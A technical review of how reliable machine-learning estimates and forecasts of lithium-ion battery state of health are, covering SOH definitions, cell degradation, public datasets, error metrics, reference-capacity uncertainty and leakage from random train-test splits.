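# Reliability of machine-learning state-of-health forecasts for lithium-ion batteries in safety-critical use

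## State of health and how a learned model estimates it

As a lithium-ion battery ages, it stores less charge and delivers it less readily. Most engineers define a battery's state of health (SOH) as its present capacity as a percentage of its capacity when new. Operators of electric cars, drones, aircraft and grid storage want to know the SOH when they decide how far a vehicle can go, how fast to charge a battery and when to retire it, but they cannot measure it while the battery is in use. Researchers have therefore trained machine-learning models to infer SOH from voltage, current and temperature, often with reported errors below one percentage point. How far a safety decision can rely on these error figures depends first on what the model predicted and what its developers compared the predictions with.

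Most of this research concerns the single cell, the smallest complete battery. Manufacturers join cells into modules, and modules into the pack that goes into a vehicle or installation. Each pack has a battery management system (BMS), the electronics and software that measure voltage, current and temperature and keep them within limits. The BMS supplies the data for a learned SOH model and may also run it.

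### What the percentage refers to

Capacity is the charge, in ampere-hours (Ah), that a fully charged cell delivers before its voltage falls to a set lower limit. For example, a cell rated at 1.10 Ah might deliver 1.07 Ah on its first full discharge and 0.88 Ah some years later. Its state of health (SOH) is then 0.88 / 1.10 = 80.0% relative to its rated capacity, or 0.88 / 1.07 = 82.2% relative to its initial capacity. An operator who replaces cells at 80% would replace this one only if SOH is calculated from the rated capacity.

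Researchers use both conventions, sometimes on the same cells. *Machine Learning Pipeline for Battery State of Health Estimation* (Roman, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) divides by the capacity at the first cycle. *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (Severson, Attia and colleagues, 2019), which produced the records for 124 of the 179 cells in Roman's study, counts a cell as finished at 80% of its nominal (rated) capacity. SOH measured against initial capacity can rise slightly above 100%, as it did in the 81% of Severson's cells whose capacity was higher at cycle 100 than at the start.

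Internal resistance offers another measure. It grows with age, and under load it lowers the cell's voltage and turns energy into heat. The usual thresholds for taking a battery out of an electric vehicle, according to the textbook chapter *Battery State of Health Estimation*, are a capacity of 80% of the rated value or a doubled resistance. One way to express resistance as a percentage is

SOH_R = 100 × (R_end − R_now) / (R_end − R_new),

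where R_end is the resistance at which the battery should retire. If the invented cell started at 16 milliohms, now has 24 and should retire at 32, its SOH_R is 50%. The same cell therefore stands at 80%, 82% or 50%.

TWAICE's *State of health (SoH)*, an encyclopedia entry from a battery-analytics company, explains that some users similarly rescale capacity so that zero marks the end of life. If the end of life is set at 80%, a cell that retains 90% of its capacity is at 50% on the rescaled measure, and an error of one percentage point in capacity becomes an error of five. SOH can also be based on energy instead of charge, as in United Nations Global Technical Regulation No. 22. According to EVKX's *State of Health (SoH)*, a reference page on electric vehicles, the regulation distinguishes the vehicle's own estimate from the measured value. Learned models usually estimate capacity, and from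 here on SOH means the capacity ratio unless stated otherwise.

### Why cells fade

A cell works by moving lithium ions between two electrodes. Charging moves them from the positive electrode to the negative one, usually graphite, and discharging moves them back. Capacity falls when fewer ions can move between the electrodes, called loss of lithium inventory, or when the electrodes can hold fewer ions, called loss of active material (Edge, O'Kane et al., 2021, *Lithium ion battery degradation*).

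Much of the lost lithium goes into a film called the solid-electrolyte interphase, which forms where the negative electrode touches the liquid electrolyte. Forming the film reduces the cell's capacity by about 10% on the first cycle. The film then protects the electrode from further reaction, though imperfectly. It keeps thickening even in an unused battery, roughly with the square root of time, and heat speeds up the growth. The cell also loses active material when uneven lithium concentrations inside the electrode particles create stresses that crack them, causing some to lose electrical contact.

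Lithium plating is a third process, in which lithium settles on the surface of the negative electrode as metal instead of entering it. Fast charging, low temperatures and a nearly full battery all promote it. Edge and colleagues note that below freezing, even a moderate charging current can be enough. Some of the metal dissolves again on discharge, and the rest reacts with the electrolyte or ends up isolated as "dead lithium". The plated metal can also grow into needles that pierce the separator between the electrodes and short-circuit the cell.

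These processes reinforce one another, so capacity fade is seldom linear. The review *Challenges and Opportunities for Second-life Batteries* (2023) attributes the steady early loss to the surface film and the faster later loss to plating. The transition between them is called the knee. Severson and colleagues propose a related mechanism for their own cells, whose negative electrodes can hold more lithium than the cells supply. Losing material from these electrodes changes the voltage curve but does not reduce capacity at first. Once the electrode becomes too small for the remaining lithium, plating begins and capacity drops quickly. A cell can thus keep its SOH for hundreds of cycles while damage accumulates. Early capacity therefore predicts later capacity poorly. Severson and colleagues cite an experiment on 24 cells in which capacity at cycle 80 had a correlation of only 0.1 with capacity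 at cycle 500.

### Why nobody reads capacity off a working battery

A laboratory measures a cell's reference capacity by charging it fully, discharging it at a fixed current and temperature, and adding up the charge that comes out. For *Oxford Battery Degradation Dataset 1*, Howey and Birkl (2017) did this after every 100 simulated drives. Their cells hold 740 milliampere-hours, so each full charge or discharge took about an hour in the test at 740 milliamperes and up to 18.5 hours in the slow test at 40 milliamperes.

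A car or drone in service rarely offers such conditions. Its owner recharges it half empty, the current fluctuates, and the temperature changes with the weather. The BMS can count the charge that flows in during a partial recharge, but calculating capacity from that amount also requires the fraction of the full range that the recharge covered, and small errors in that fraction carry over to the capacity. Resistance is quicker to measure, but it depends on temperature and on how full the cell is. *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Mathematical Modelling for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health Estimation* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a cell may therefore yield only a few reference measurements in its whole life. A learned model has to estimate the state of health between those measurements.

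### From a charging curve to a percentage

The pipeline of Roman and colleagues, for example, estimates state of health from an ordinary charge. The charger holds the current constant until the cell reaches its upper voltage limit, then holds the voltage there while the current tapers off. An ageing cell reaches the limit sooner and spends longer in the tapering phase. For 47 cells, the pipeline uses the voltage as it rises from 3.9 to 4.2 volts and the current as it tapers, until it has dropped by 40%. For eight others, which had no tapering phase, it uses only the voltage segment. For the remaining 124, which were fast-charged, it uses only the gentler last stage of the charge, above 80% full. The method needs as little as 15 minutes of data, and the battery does not have to start empty.

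Roman and colleagues then turn each piece of curve into features, single numbers that summarise it. They compute 30 in all, including the duration of each piece, its slope, the energy that flowed during it and its distance from a straight line. A few features describe the cell's history, such as the total charge it has delivered. Temperature is not among them, although a BMS records it. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that temperature changes during charging could distort the curves and suggest adding temperature as an input.

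A selection procedure then ranks the features, drops the least useful and repeats, each time checking the error on cells left out of training. It kept 18 features for a mixed group of cells and five for the fast-charged ones.

Training pairs the features of each charge with a label, the capacity from a complete charge and discharge divided by the first-cycle capacity. Roman and colleagues trained four algorithms on these pairs:

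- Bayesian ridge regression, which forms a weighted sum of the features;
- Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth function and attaches a variance to it;
- a random forest, here the average of 1,500 decision trees;
- an ensemble of small neural networks.

When the trained model receives the features of a new charge, it returns an SOH, for example 0.87, with an interval around it.

Other models take the recorded signals directly as a sequence instead of using hand-made features. Convolutional networks slide short filters along the curve to detect local shapes. Recurrent networks, such as the long short-term memory (LSTM), carry a running summary from one time step to the next. Transformers relate every point in the record to every other. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have used all of these alongside the older feature-based methods, which still do well when data are scarce. The newest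 models are large ones pre-trained on text or general time series and then adapted to batteries. *Large Models for Battery Prognostics and Health Management* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, describes this work as "still in its infancy".

### The cells behind the published errors

Roman's 179 cells come from four public sources that are used throughout the field. *Lithium-ion battery data and where to find it* (dos Reis, Strange and colleagues, 2021) lists them among more than 30 datasets. Severson's fast-charging experiment is the largest of the four, and NASA's *Li-ion Battery Aging Datasets* hold the oldest records. The Oxford cells are those of Howey and Birkl. CALCE, the Center for Advanced Life Cycle Engineering at the University of Maryland, supplies several series of small cells for portable electronics. The table gives currents as C-rates. A current of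 1C would discharge a cell's rated capacity in one hour, and 4C would do so in 15 minutes.

| Dataset | Cells | Chemistry (positive electrode) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severson and colleagues | 124 cylindrical, 1.1 Ah | Lithium iron phosphate | 30 °C; 72 fast-charging schemes; every discharge at 4C |
| NASA | 34 cylindrical, 2 Ah | Unconfirmed | 4, 24 and 43 °C; one charging method, various discharge currents |
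| Howey and Birkl (Oxford) | 8 pouch, 0.74 Ah | Lithium cobalt oxide with nickel manganese cobalt oxide | 40 °C; discharge imitates city driving |
| CALCE | 27 prismatic, 0.9 to 1.35 Ah; 16 pouch, 1.5 Ah | Lithium cobalt oxide | Mostly room temperature; various currents and depths of discharge |

NASA also hosts a later set of 28 lithium cobalt oxide cells with randomly chosen discharge currents. The table gives no chemistry for the 34 older cells because dos Reis and colleagues could not confirm it. Roman and colleagues list their NASA cells as lithium cobalt oxide, based on manufacturers' information that they did not verify. NASA ended its older tests at a 30% loss of rated capacity, from 2 to 1.4 Ah, while Severson and colleagues ended theirs at a 20% loss.

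All the cells in the table are small and were aged in a laboratory. None of the tests reproduces the load an aircraft puts on its battery. Dos Reis and colleagues list separate data for aircraft and argue that each application needs its own data.

Roman's estimation errors vary sharply across these sources. On the fast-charged cells, the neural-network ensemble had a root-mean-square error of 0.45% and the random forest had one of 0.14%. On the 47 CALCE and NASA cells, which differ in shape, maker and discharge pattern, the same ensemble's average error was 4.26%, and the four algorithms ranged from 2.7% to 5.5%. The 0.45% reported in the paper's abstract is therefore the result for one cell model at one temperature and one discharge current, not a measure of the method's general accuracy.

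### Estimating, forecasting and predicting remaining life

Roman's models estimate a cell's current state of health (SOH). A forecast gives its SOH at a later time, and a prediction of remaining useful life gives the number of cycles left before its SOH crosses a threshold. The mathematics can be similar, since a network that reads the last ten measurements can be trained to output either today's SOH or next month's, but the errors are not comparable.

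Researchers have used Severson's 124 cells both to estimate present capacity and to predict total life. *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* used each cell's first 100 cycles to predict how many cycles it would last in total. The best error in the published version is 9.1%, or about 73 cycles of an average life of 806. Roman's error in estimating present capacity is 0.45%, one-twentieth of that percentage, or about 5 milliampere-hours of 1.1 Ah. Severson's is arguably the more impressive result despite the larger percentage, because the prediction was made when a typical cell had used an eighth of its life and lost no capacity, and guessing the average life of the training cells would have given an error of about 30%.

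A small error in SOH can also cause a large error in estimated remaining life. A cell at 85% SOH that loses 0.02 percentage points per cycle has 250 cycles left before it reaches 80%. If its SOH is estimated at 86%, the same calculation gives 300 cycles, which is 20% too many. The calculation assumes a constant rate of fade, which no longer holds if the cell reaches a knee, where fade accelerates.

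How far ahead a model forecasts matters just as much. Filgueira da Silva, Ozkan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Transfer Learning for Li-ion Battery State of Health Forecasting*, trained an LSTM to predict the next SOH value from the previous ten, together with the charging and discharging currents. SOH changes little in a single step, so the last known value is a fair guess at the next. Over hundreds of cycles it no longer is, and the forecast also depends on assumptions about how the owner will treat the battery.

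Filgueira da Silva and colleagues also call the cells and conditions on which a model trains the source domain, and the different set on which it has to work the target domain. Both terms apply to estimates and forecasts. In their study, both domains consist of simulated cells, but the target cells follow a different set of currents, and some have electrode proportions outside the range of the source cells. For a vehicle, the source domain is typically a laboratory dataset like those in the table, and the target domain is a pack in use on the road or in the air.

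### Decisions that may rest on the number

A flight planner for a drone or an electric aircraft needs an estimate of present SOH that is not too high. If a drone's pack delivered 100 watt-hours when new and its operator keeps 20 in reserve, an estimated SOH of 90% allows flights of up to 70 watt-hours. If the true SOH is 85%, the drone lands from a 70-watt-hour flight with only 15 left, so the five-point error has used a quarter of the reserve. Resistance also matters, because a worn pack may be unable to supply the power for a climb or a vertical landing while it still holds charge.

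Two cells with the same SOH may need different charging limits. Filgueira da Silva and colleagues name fast charging that adapts to the battery's age as one use of SOH, in which the BMS would reduce the current as the cell deteriorates. But the reason to reduce it is often lithium plating, and whether a cell will plate depends on the state of its negative electrode. That state can worsen while capacity stays level, as it did in Severson's cells.

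Owners usually replace a battery pack when its estimated state of health falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, an error of two percentage points could change the decision for a pack at 81%, but not for one at 95%. Measuring state of health against rated rather than initial capacity can shift the estimate by a similar amount.

Retired packs may go on to less demanding uses such as stationary storage, where the buyer needs a forecast of future ageing more than an estimate of current health. Ageing depends on a cell's history, so two cells with the same capacity today can fade at different rates if one has been regularly exposed to heat or fast charging. For a buyer comparing two packs at 78% SOH, records of past use may be more useful than a more precise SOH estimate.

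## What RMSE and R-squared measure and what they hide

Papers on SOH usually report the mean absolute error (MAE), the root-mean-square error (RMSE) and R-squared (R²), also called the coefficient of determination. Each condenses thousands of separate errors into a single number, so a model can score well on all three and still be badly wrong about a particular cell. This matters because an operator has to decide about a particular battery on a particular day. *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Mathematical Modelling for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health Estimation* cautions that average error alone does not show whether an individual estimate is reliable.

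### The formulas

Suppose a test contains n measurements. For measurement i, yᵢ is the reference SOH and ŷᵢ is the model's estimate, and ȳ is the mean of all the reference values. Yao and Kowal (2026), in *Degradation-aligned self-supervised learning for state of health estimation of lithium-ion batteries*, use four metrics:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

Maximum error = the largest |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

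R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

For a cell with reference values of 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80%, a model might return 100.5, 95.5, 89.5, 85.5 and 83%. Four errors are half a point, and the last, the maximum error, is three points. The MAE is 1.0 point, the RMSE is 1.4 points and R² is 0.96. The RMSE is higher than the MAE because squaring gives the large error more weight. The two are equal only if all errors have the same size, so a wide gap between them suggests a few large errors.

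Papers also report errors in different units. An "error of 1%" usually means one percentage point of SOH, but some papers divide each error by the true value, so an error of one point on a cell at 80% SOH counts as 1.25%. Mean squared errors can look tiny when SOH runs from 0 to 1. *Incremental Multistep Forecasting of Battery Degradation Using Pseudo Targets* (2025) converts one published mean squared error, 0.022 on eight NASA cells, to an RMSE of 0.148, which would be almost 15 percentage points on that scale.

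### Why R-squared depends on the spread of health

Dividing both sums in the formula for R² by n turns the upper one into RMSE² and the lower one into the variance of the reference values, which is their average squared distance from the mean:

R² = 1 − RMSE² / Var(y)

R² compares the model's errors with those from always guessing the average SOH of the test set. A perfect model scores 1, one that does only as well as that guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. One of the networks that Yao and Kowal trained with very few labelled measurements, for comparison, had an RMSE of 14 points and an R² of −0.085.

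The variance depends on the test cells, not the model. In the example above, it is 50. If the same model made the same five errors on a cell measured at 92, 91, 90, 89 and 88%, the variance would be 2, and R² would drop from 0.96 to 0.

*Data-driven and hybrid ageing models*, a summary from the EU co-funded battery project NEMO, describes a model whose R² was lower in the test where its error was smaller. The model estimates SOH from electrical measurements using a network pre-trained on tabular data. Across validation cells at 5, 25 and 45 °C, some above 80% SOH and some below, its average MAE was 0.63% and its R² was 0.97. On a standard driving profile for cars, after training on constant-current data, its MAE was 0.45% and its R² was 0.85.

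The spread of SOH in the two sets explains how this can happen. NEMO does not give it, but rearranging the formula yields an estimate:

standard deviation of SOH = RMSE / √(1 − R²)

The RMSE is at least as large as the MAE, and about 1.25 times as large if the errors follow a bell curve. On that basis, the standard deviation of the state-of-health values is roughly 3.6 to 4.6 points for the validation cells and 1.2 to 1.5 points for the driving profile. If the values were evenly spread, they would cover about 13 to 16 points in the first set and 4 to 5 in the second. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded averages, and they are not NEMO's own results. If the driving-profile values had varied as widely as those of the validation cells, the same error would have given an R² of about 0.985.

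Yao and Kowal's results show the same effect on single cells. They took four CALCE cells of one type, aged to different depths, and tested their network on each in turn. They trained it first on unlabelled charging curves and then on a small share of labelled ones. The table gives the results with 10% of the labels. The standard deviations come from the formula above.

| Test cell | RMSE (points) | R² | Standard deviation of SOH (calculated) | Maximum error (points) |
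|---|---|---|---|---|
| CX2-37, least aged | 2.22 | 0.949 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| CX2-34 | 2.25 | 0.972 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| CX2-36 | 3.21 | 0.936 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| CX2-38, most aged | 5.76 | 0.904 | 18.6 | 31.1 |

The RMSE for the most aged cell is 5.76, which is 2.6 times that for the least aged, yet R² falls only from 0.949 to 0.904 because the most aged cell's measured values are more spread out. With the least aged cell's narrower spread, the same RMSE would have given an R² of about 0.66. An R² above 0.9 can therefore accompany a 31-point error, which Yao and Kowal trace to a single outlier late in the cell's life. The maximum error always depends on one measurement, which may be faulty, and it tends to grow with the size of the test set, but it is the only one of the four metrics that shows such an error.

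### What a forecast has to beat

The simplest forecast of SOH is the last known value. If a cell falls evenly from 100% to 80% over 1,000 cycles, it loses 0.02 points per cycle, so this forecast is always 0.02 points too high and its RMSE is 0.02. Values spread evenly over 20 points have a variance of 20²/12, or 33.3, which makes R² about 0.99999. The forecast achieves these near-perfect scores without any knowledge of batteries. The one-step forecasting network of Filgueira da Silva and colleagues receives the last known SOH as an input.

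The same rule soon fails at longer range:

| Cycles ahead | Error of the last-value forecast (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.99999 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.25 |

R² falls partly because the error grows and partly because a forecast 200 cycles ahead cannot be scored on the first 200 cycles, so the true values used in the calculation span a narrower range.

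One remedy is to measure the error in the predicted change in capacity as well as in the predicted capacity itself. Desai and Ferrari report both for their model, with an average error of 1.68% in absolute capacity and agreement to within 0.16% on the change from cycle to cycle. Whether 0.16% is good depends on how much the capacity changes, and for the steadily fading cell above, it would be eight times the actual change per cycle.

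A useful forecast should beat at least four simple rivals at the horizon that matters for the decision:

- the last known value;
- the last known value continued along the recent slope;
- a curve fitted to the training cells that uses only the cycle number;
- a small conventional model, such as a random forest, given the same data.

The second baseline would be exact for the steadily fading cell but fails at a knee. Yao and Kowal tested the third, a straight line fitted to SOH against cycle number, using 1% of their labels, about a dozen measurements. On cell CX2-34 it reached an RMSE of 3.19 points and an R² of 0.944, better than two of the three pre-trained networks in the comparison. Their preferred network did better still, with 2.33 points and 0.970. The line works because all four cells went through the same charging and discharging routine, and it would have little value for vehicles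 with different histories. But a model tested only on such uniform cells has to outperform the line to show that it uses any information from the voltage.

Conventional models also remain competitive with neural networks at long horizons. *Long-horizon Forecasting of Sodium-ion Battery Charge-profile Evolution and Degradation* (2026) compares six neural networks with three tree-based models on a different battery chemistry. At the longest common horizon, 20,000 time steps, the network that best forecast the charging voltage had an MAE of 2.42 points in SOH, compared with 2.25 for a random forest. Another network had the lowest error, 1.95.

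Large pre-trained forecasting models need the same check. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) reports that, on data from computing services rather than batteries, repeating the last seasonal period beat every such model on every dataset and horizon. The paper uses a scaled error, which is the model's MAE divided by the naive rule's MAE on earlier data. Battery papers could report a similar ratio, using the MAE of a last-value forecast as the denominator.

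Forecast error normally grows with the horizon, so a forecast whose error does not grow should be checked. Lim and See (2026), in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, trained a network on Severson's cells to forecast SOH over the next 80 cycles. One version updates an internal description of the cell step by step, and its error grows with the horizon. Another version predicts all 80 values at once, and its error is about the same at every horizon. At five cycles, its error is twice as large as the first version's. Lim and See conclude that it had learned an average slope and applied it everywhere.

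Forecast error also depends on the cell's age when the forecast begins. In *Prognosis of Multivariate Battery State of Performance and Health via Transformers* (2023), 85% of capacity forecasts for fast-charged cells stayed within 3% error up to 2,000 cycles ahead. For forecasts that began between cycles 750 and 1,000, the error limit that covered 85% of cases rose to around 20%. *Gaussian process regression for forecasting battery state of health* (2017) describes a similar problem early in a cell's life. Its model beat a simple autoregressive baseline, which extends a series from its own past values, but first predicted a cell's end of life far too late and then, as new data came in, far too early. An operator who must order a replacement 200 cycles in advance needs the error for forecasts 200 cycles ahead, broken down by the cell's age at the time of the forecast.

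### How averages conceal bad cells and old cells

Most papers pool all test measurements before they calculate the RMSE. Suppose a test covers 100 cells with equally many measurements each. For 99 of them the RMSE is 0.5 points, and for the last it is 10. The pooled RMSE is

√[ (99 × 0.5² + 1 × 10²) / 100 ] = 1.12 points.

The RMSE of 1.1 points applies to none of the cells, though a reader would consider it a decent result and might assume that it applies to all of them. If SOH is spread evenly over 20 points, the pooled R² is still 0.96.

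Pooling hides even more if the cell with the large error fails early. A cell that fails after 200 cycles contributes 200 measurements, while one that lasts 1,000 cycles contributes 1,000. With those counts, the pooled RMSE in the example falls to 0.67 points, although the model is just as wrong about the failing cell. Calculating the error separately for each cell and reporting the median and the worst avoids both problems. It also shows how many independent cases the test contains, which matters because a thousand measurements of one cell are weak evidence of how the model will perform on another.

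Averages conceal old age in a similar way. Of the SOH values in Lim and See's data, 83% lie above 95%, 11% between 90 and 95%, and only 6% between 85 and 90%. They broke down their results on 14 cells kept out of training:

| SOH range | MAE with physical constraints (points) | MAE without (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 95 to 100% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 90 to 95% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 85 to 90% | 1.85 | 1.35 |

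The constraints penalise both forecasts of improving health and estimates that disagree with the cell's resistance. They reduced the error in the middle range, where Lim and See locate the knee, and increased it in the lowest range, but left the overall MAE unchanged. With or without the constraints, the error in the lowest range was more than double the overall MAE. The test cells had too few measurements below 85% for a separate result, so the table does not reach the usual 80% retirement threshold.

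Old cells are rare in the data because ageing them is slow and expensive. Yao and Kowal found that a few labels from late life reduced the network's error more than the same number from early life. With 5% of the training data labelled, its MAE on CX2-34 was 1.37 points when all the labels came from below 60% SOH, and 11.7 points when they all came from above 85%. The charging curve changes little in early life, so labels from that period give the network little to learn from.

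### Why the direction of an error matters

MAE, RMSE and R² all ignore the sign of an error. A model that always estimates state of health two percentage points too high scores the same on all three as one that always estimates it two points too low, but only the first could lead an operator to rely on energy the battery does not have.

Vanem, Liang and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Approaches to Diagnostics and State of Health Monitoring*, describe how battery-powered ships calculate their available energy by multiplying initial capacity, state of charge (how full the battery is) and SOH. Suppose a ship's battery stored 1,000 kilowatt-hours when new and is 60% full. At a true SOH of 80%, it holds 480 kilowatt-hours. An SOH estimate of 85% gives 510, so the crew may plan to use 30 kilowatt-hours that the battery does not hold. An estimate of 75% gives 450, which leaves energy unused and may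 lead the owner to replace the battery early. Vanem and colleagues note that losing propulsion at a critical moment can end in a collision or a grounding.

The mean signed error, or bias, shows which way a model leans:

bias = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

The bias, or mean error, is related to the RMSE by RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors. A constant bias is easy to correct once measured, but scatter is not. Underestimates for young cells can cancel overestimates for old ones, so a bias near zero does not prove that the forecasts are safe.

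Skewed data make it likely that a model will have a low average error but greatly overestimate the SOH of old cells. In Lim and See's data, a model that predicted 97.5% for every cell would have an MAE of only about 2.2 points, assuming SOH values are spread evenly within each range, but it would overestimate the oldest cells by about ten points. Lim and See trained their network on old cells more often to prevent this. A model that still tends to predict values near the most common SOH will make worn cells look healthier than they are. Test results should therefore include the size and frequency of overestimates among the oldest cells, which an operator also needs to set a one-sided safety margin.

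### How well anyone knows the reference capacity

Every metric so far compares forecasts with a reference capacity as if it were exact, but that capacity is measured and has errors of its own. Hußenether, Rufino Júnior and colleagues examined these errors in new cylindrical cells of three chemistries (*Analysis of the Measurement Uncertainties in the Characterization Tests of Lithium-Ion Cells*, 2026). They discharged each cell over about three hours at 25 °C, following international standards. The capacities from consecutive discharges differed by no more than 0.5% of the rated capacity, well within the 3% that the standard allows for a cell to count as ready for testing. The maximum uncertainty in the measured capacity was much larger, between 3.6% and 6.7% depending on the cell.

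Hußenether and colleagues give a worked example of the uncertainty in measured capacity, using a cell that delivered 3.04 Ah. The tester's current reading was uncertain by 0.012 A in 1.133 A, or about 1.1%. Capacity rose by 0.192% per degree, and the cell's temperature was uncertain by 2.9 degrees, which adds nearly 0.6%. The largest contribution, 0.14 Ah or 4.6%, came from the voltage at the start of the discharge, which indicates how full the cell was. They combined their estimates conservatively, so most actual errors should be smaller.

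For SOH, the relevant figure is often closer to 0.5% than to 6.7%. SOH is a ratio, so a constant error in the current reading largely cancels out if a laboratory tests the cell on the same equipment when new and when old. Differences between the two tests still affect the result. With the temperature coefficient above, a cell retested at 20 °C instead of 25 °C would appear to have lost an extra 1% of its capacity.

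The test current also affects the measured capacity. Barai, Uddin and colleagues explain in *A comparison of methodologies for the non-invasive characterisation of commercial Li-ion cells* that a higher current lowers the cell's voltage, so the cell reaches its lower voltage limit before it has released all its charge. One international standard prescribes a three-hour discharge for cells in electric cars and a one-hour discharge for those in hybrids. Because resistance rises with age, the faster test will generally show more fade in the same cell. Fast tests also heat the cell. Barai and colleagues cite a very fast discharge that warmed a cell from −10 °C to 45 °C. The tests can also cause ageing. A full set of them at four temperatures reduced a cell's capacity by up to 2.8%.

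Rest time affects the result through temperature and capacity recovery. Hußenether and colleagues waited two hours after each discharge, instead of the standard half hour, to let the cell's temperature settle. Over a longer test, cells can also temporarily regain some capacity, typically after a pause. Yao and Kowal saw such recoveries in their data, so when they trained their network to recognise which of two charging curves was older, they used only curves at least 50 cycles apart.

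The reference capacity measurement is even less reliable on ships. Vanem and colleagues call the accuracy of the annual capacity test questionable because loads, temperatures and depths of discharge vary between tests.

Random errors in the reference normally make a model look worse than it is. If they are unrelated to the model's own errors, the two combine as

measured RMSE² = true RMSE² + (standard deviation of the reference error)².

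A model with a true RMSE of 0.5 points, scored against a reference with random errors of 0.5 points, would show an RMSE of 0.71. A very low figure, such as the 0.14% that Roman and colleagues reported for a random forest on fast-charged cells, may mean that the laboratory's capacity readings were very repeatable, as they can be when one machine cycles a cell at a fixed temperature for months. It may also mean that the model reproduced part of the measurement error. If the chamber is slightly warm one day, both the charging curve and the measured capacity change, and a model can learn the connection. Data cleaning can lower the figure further. Yao and Kowal, for example, removed capacity values far from the local trend, which eliminates faulty readings but may also eliminate some genuine jumps.

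RMSE and R-squared do not reveal an error shared by all the reference values, because the model learns to reproduce it. A reported RMSE of 0.3 percentage points therefore describes agreement with one laboratory's test procedure. If a workshop later measures the same battery at a different temperature and current, its result may differ from the laboratory's by several points, enough to move the battery across an 80% retirement threshold.

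## How the choice of test cells changes the reported error

A model's reported error also depends on which measurements its developers use to test it. They train the model on part of a dataset and calculate its error on the rest, the held-out data. If information about the held-out data reaches the model during training, the measured error is too small. Researchers call this leakage. Battery datasets are prone to it because they often cover only a few cells, each measured hundreds of times.

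### Why a random split of cycles leaks

The simplest way to divide a dataset is to shuffle the cycles from all the cells together and hold out a fifth of the cycles for testing. The invented records below illustrate the effect of this split, listing the minutes each charge spent at constant current and the minutes it spent tapering.

| Record | Constant current | Tapering | SOH |
|---|---|---|---|
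| Cell A, cycle 400 | 50.00 | 20.00 | 92.00% |
| Cell A, cycle 401 | 49.95 | 20.05 | 91.98% |
| Cell A, cycle 402 | 49.90 | 20.10 | 91.96% |
| Cell B, cycle 400 | 50.00 | 23.00 | 90.00% |

Suppose the split holds out cycle 401 of cell A and leaves the other three records for training. The closest training records are cycles 400 and 402 of the same cell, and their average SOH of 91.98% is exactly right. A model can reach this answer by interpolating between them, without learning how charging time relates to capacity in any other cell. If the developers hold out all of cell A, the only record left is cell B's, and the same method gives 90%, an error of about two points.

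When a fifth of the cycles are held out at random for testing, 96% of them have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A battery in service has no such neighbouring measurements. Even if its owner measures its capacity once a year and it goes through 300 cycles in between, the nearest measurement can be 150 cycles away. At a fade of 0.02 points per cycle, capacity can differ by three points from the nearest measurement, compared with 0.02 points between adjacent cycles.

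The same problem occurs in biology, where related cells share a label. Cang and Sun (2026), in *Cell-level random splits leak group-owned answers in single-cell benchmarks*, estimate the leakage before training any model by measuring how many test items have relatives in the training set and how often the most similar training item is a relative. When battery cycles are split at random, practically every test cycle has other cycles from the same battery cell in the training set, so the inflation in reported accuracy depends on how easily a model can recognise them. Smooth ageing and small, stable differences between battery cells make them easy to recognise.

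Some recent work still splits cycles this way. *An Method of Assessing Lithium-Ion Battery State of Health* randomly divides the cycles of each of four NASA cells into 70% for training and 30% for testing. It averages the results of 20 runs and presents good results on all four cells as evidence that the method adapts to different batteries. Averaging reduces the effect of any one split, but all 20 splits have the same data leakage, and no model is tested on a cell that was left out of its training data.

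### What happens when developers hold out whole cells

The usual remedy is to split by cell, so that all of a cell's cycles go into either training or testing. Maher and Yerken (2025), in *Comprehensive Machine Learning for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health Estimation*, compared this method with random splitting on seven models. Random splits gave an R² of up to 0.9999 and an RMSE of 0.0815. With splits by cell, most models had an R² of around 0.91 and an RMSE of 3.

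Maher and Yerken describe the difference as an optimistic bias of up to 9%, which matches the fall in R², but the RMSE rose about 37-fold. Their abstract gives no unit for the RMSE. The formula linking RMSE and R² implies a standard deviation of roughly 8 to 10 in both cases, which is plausible if the unit is percentage points of SOH. The error would then have risen from less than a tenth of a point to three points.

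Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Charging phase health indicators for battery state-of-health estimation*, used a smaller dataset of 623 cycles from four NASA cells (B0005, B0006, B0007 and B0018) and four features of the tapering phase, such as its duration. They first tested four tree-based models by five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the cycles, divides them into five parts and tests on each part in turn. The RMSE was between 2.12% and 2.30%. They then trained on three cells and tested on the fourth, leaving out each cell in turn. Their main model, LightGBM, had an RMSE of 4.69%, and across the four models the error was on average 119% higher than in the random split.

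The ranking of the models also reversed. A random forest had the lowest error in the random split but the highest, 5.08%, on unseen batteries, and the reverse was true of LightGBM. The differences between models are small, but a developer relying on the random split would have chosen the model that did worst on unseen batteries.

Le and Nguyen's results for LightGBM on each left-out battery, in percentage points, were:

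| Battery left out | RMSE | Mean error | 95th percentile of absolute error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0005 | 3.30 | −0.16 | 6.98 | 11.12 |
| B0006 | 6.37 | −2.55 | 13.57 | 16.88 |
| B0007 | 3.48 | +2.61 | 5.98 | 15.37 |
| B0018 | 5.18 | +2.56 | 8.74 | 14.87 |

Across all four cells, 95% of errors were below 9.8 points. Le and Nguyen also give an overall maximum error of 15.2 points, which conflicts with the 16.88 points for B0006.

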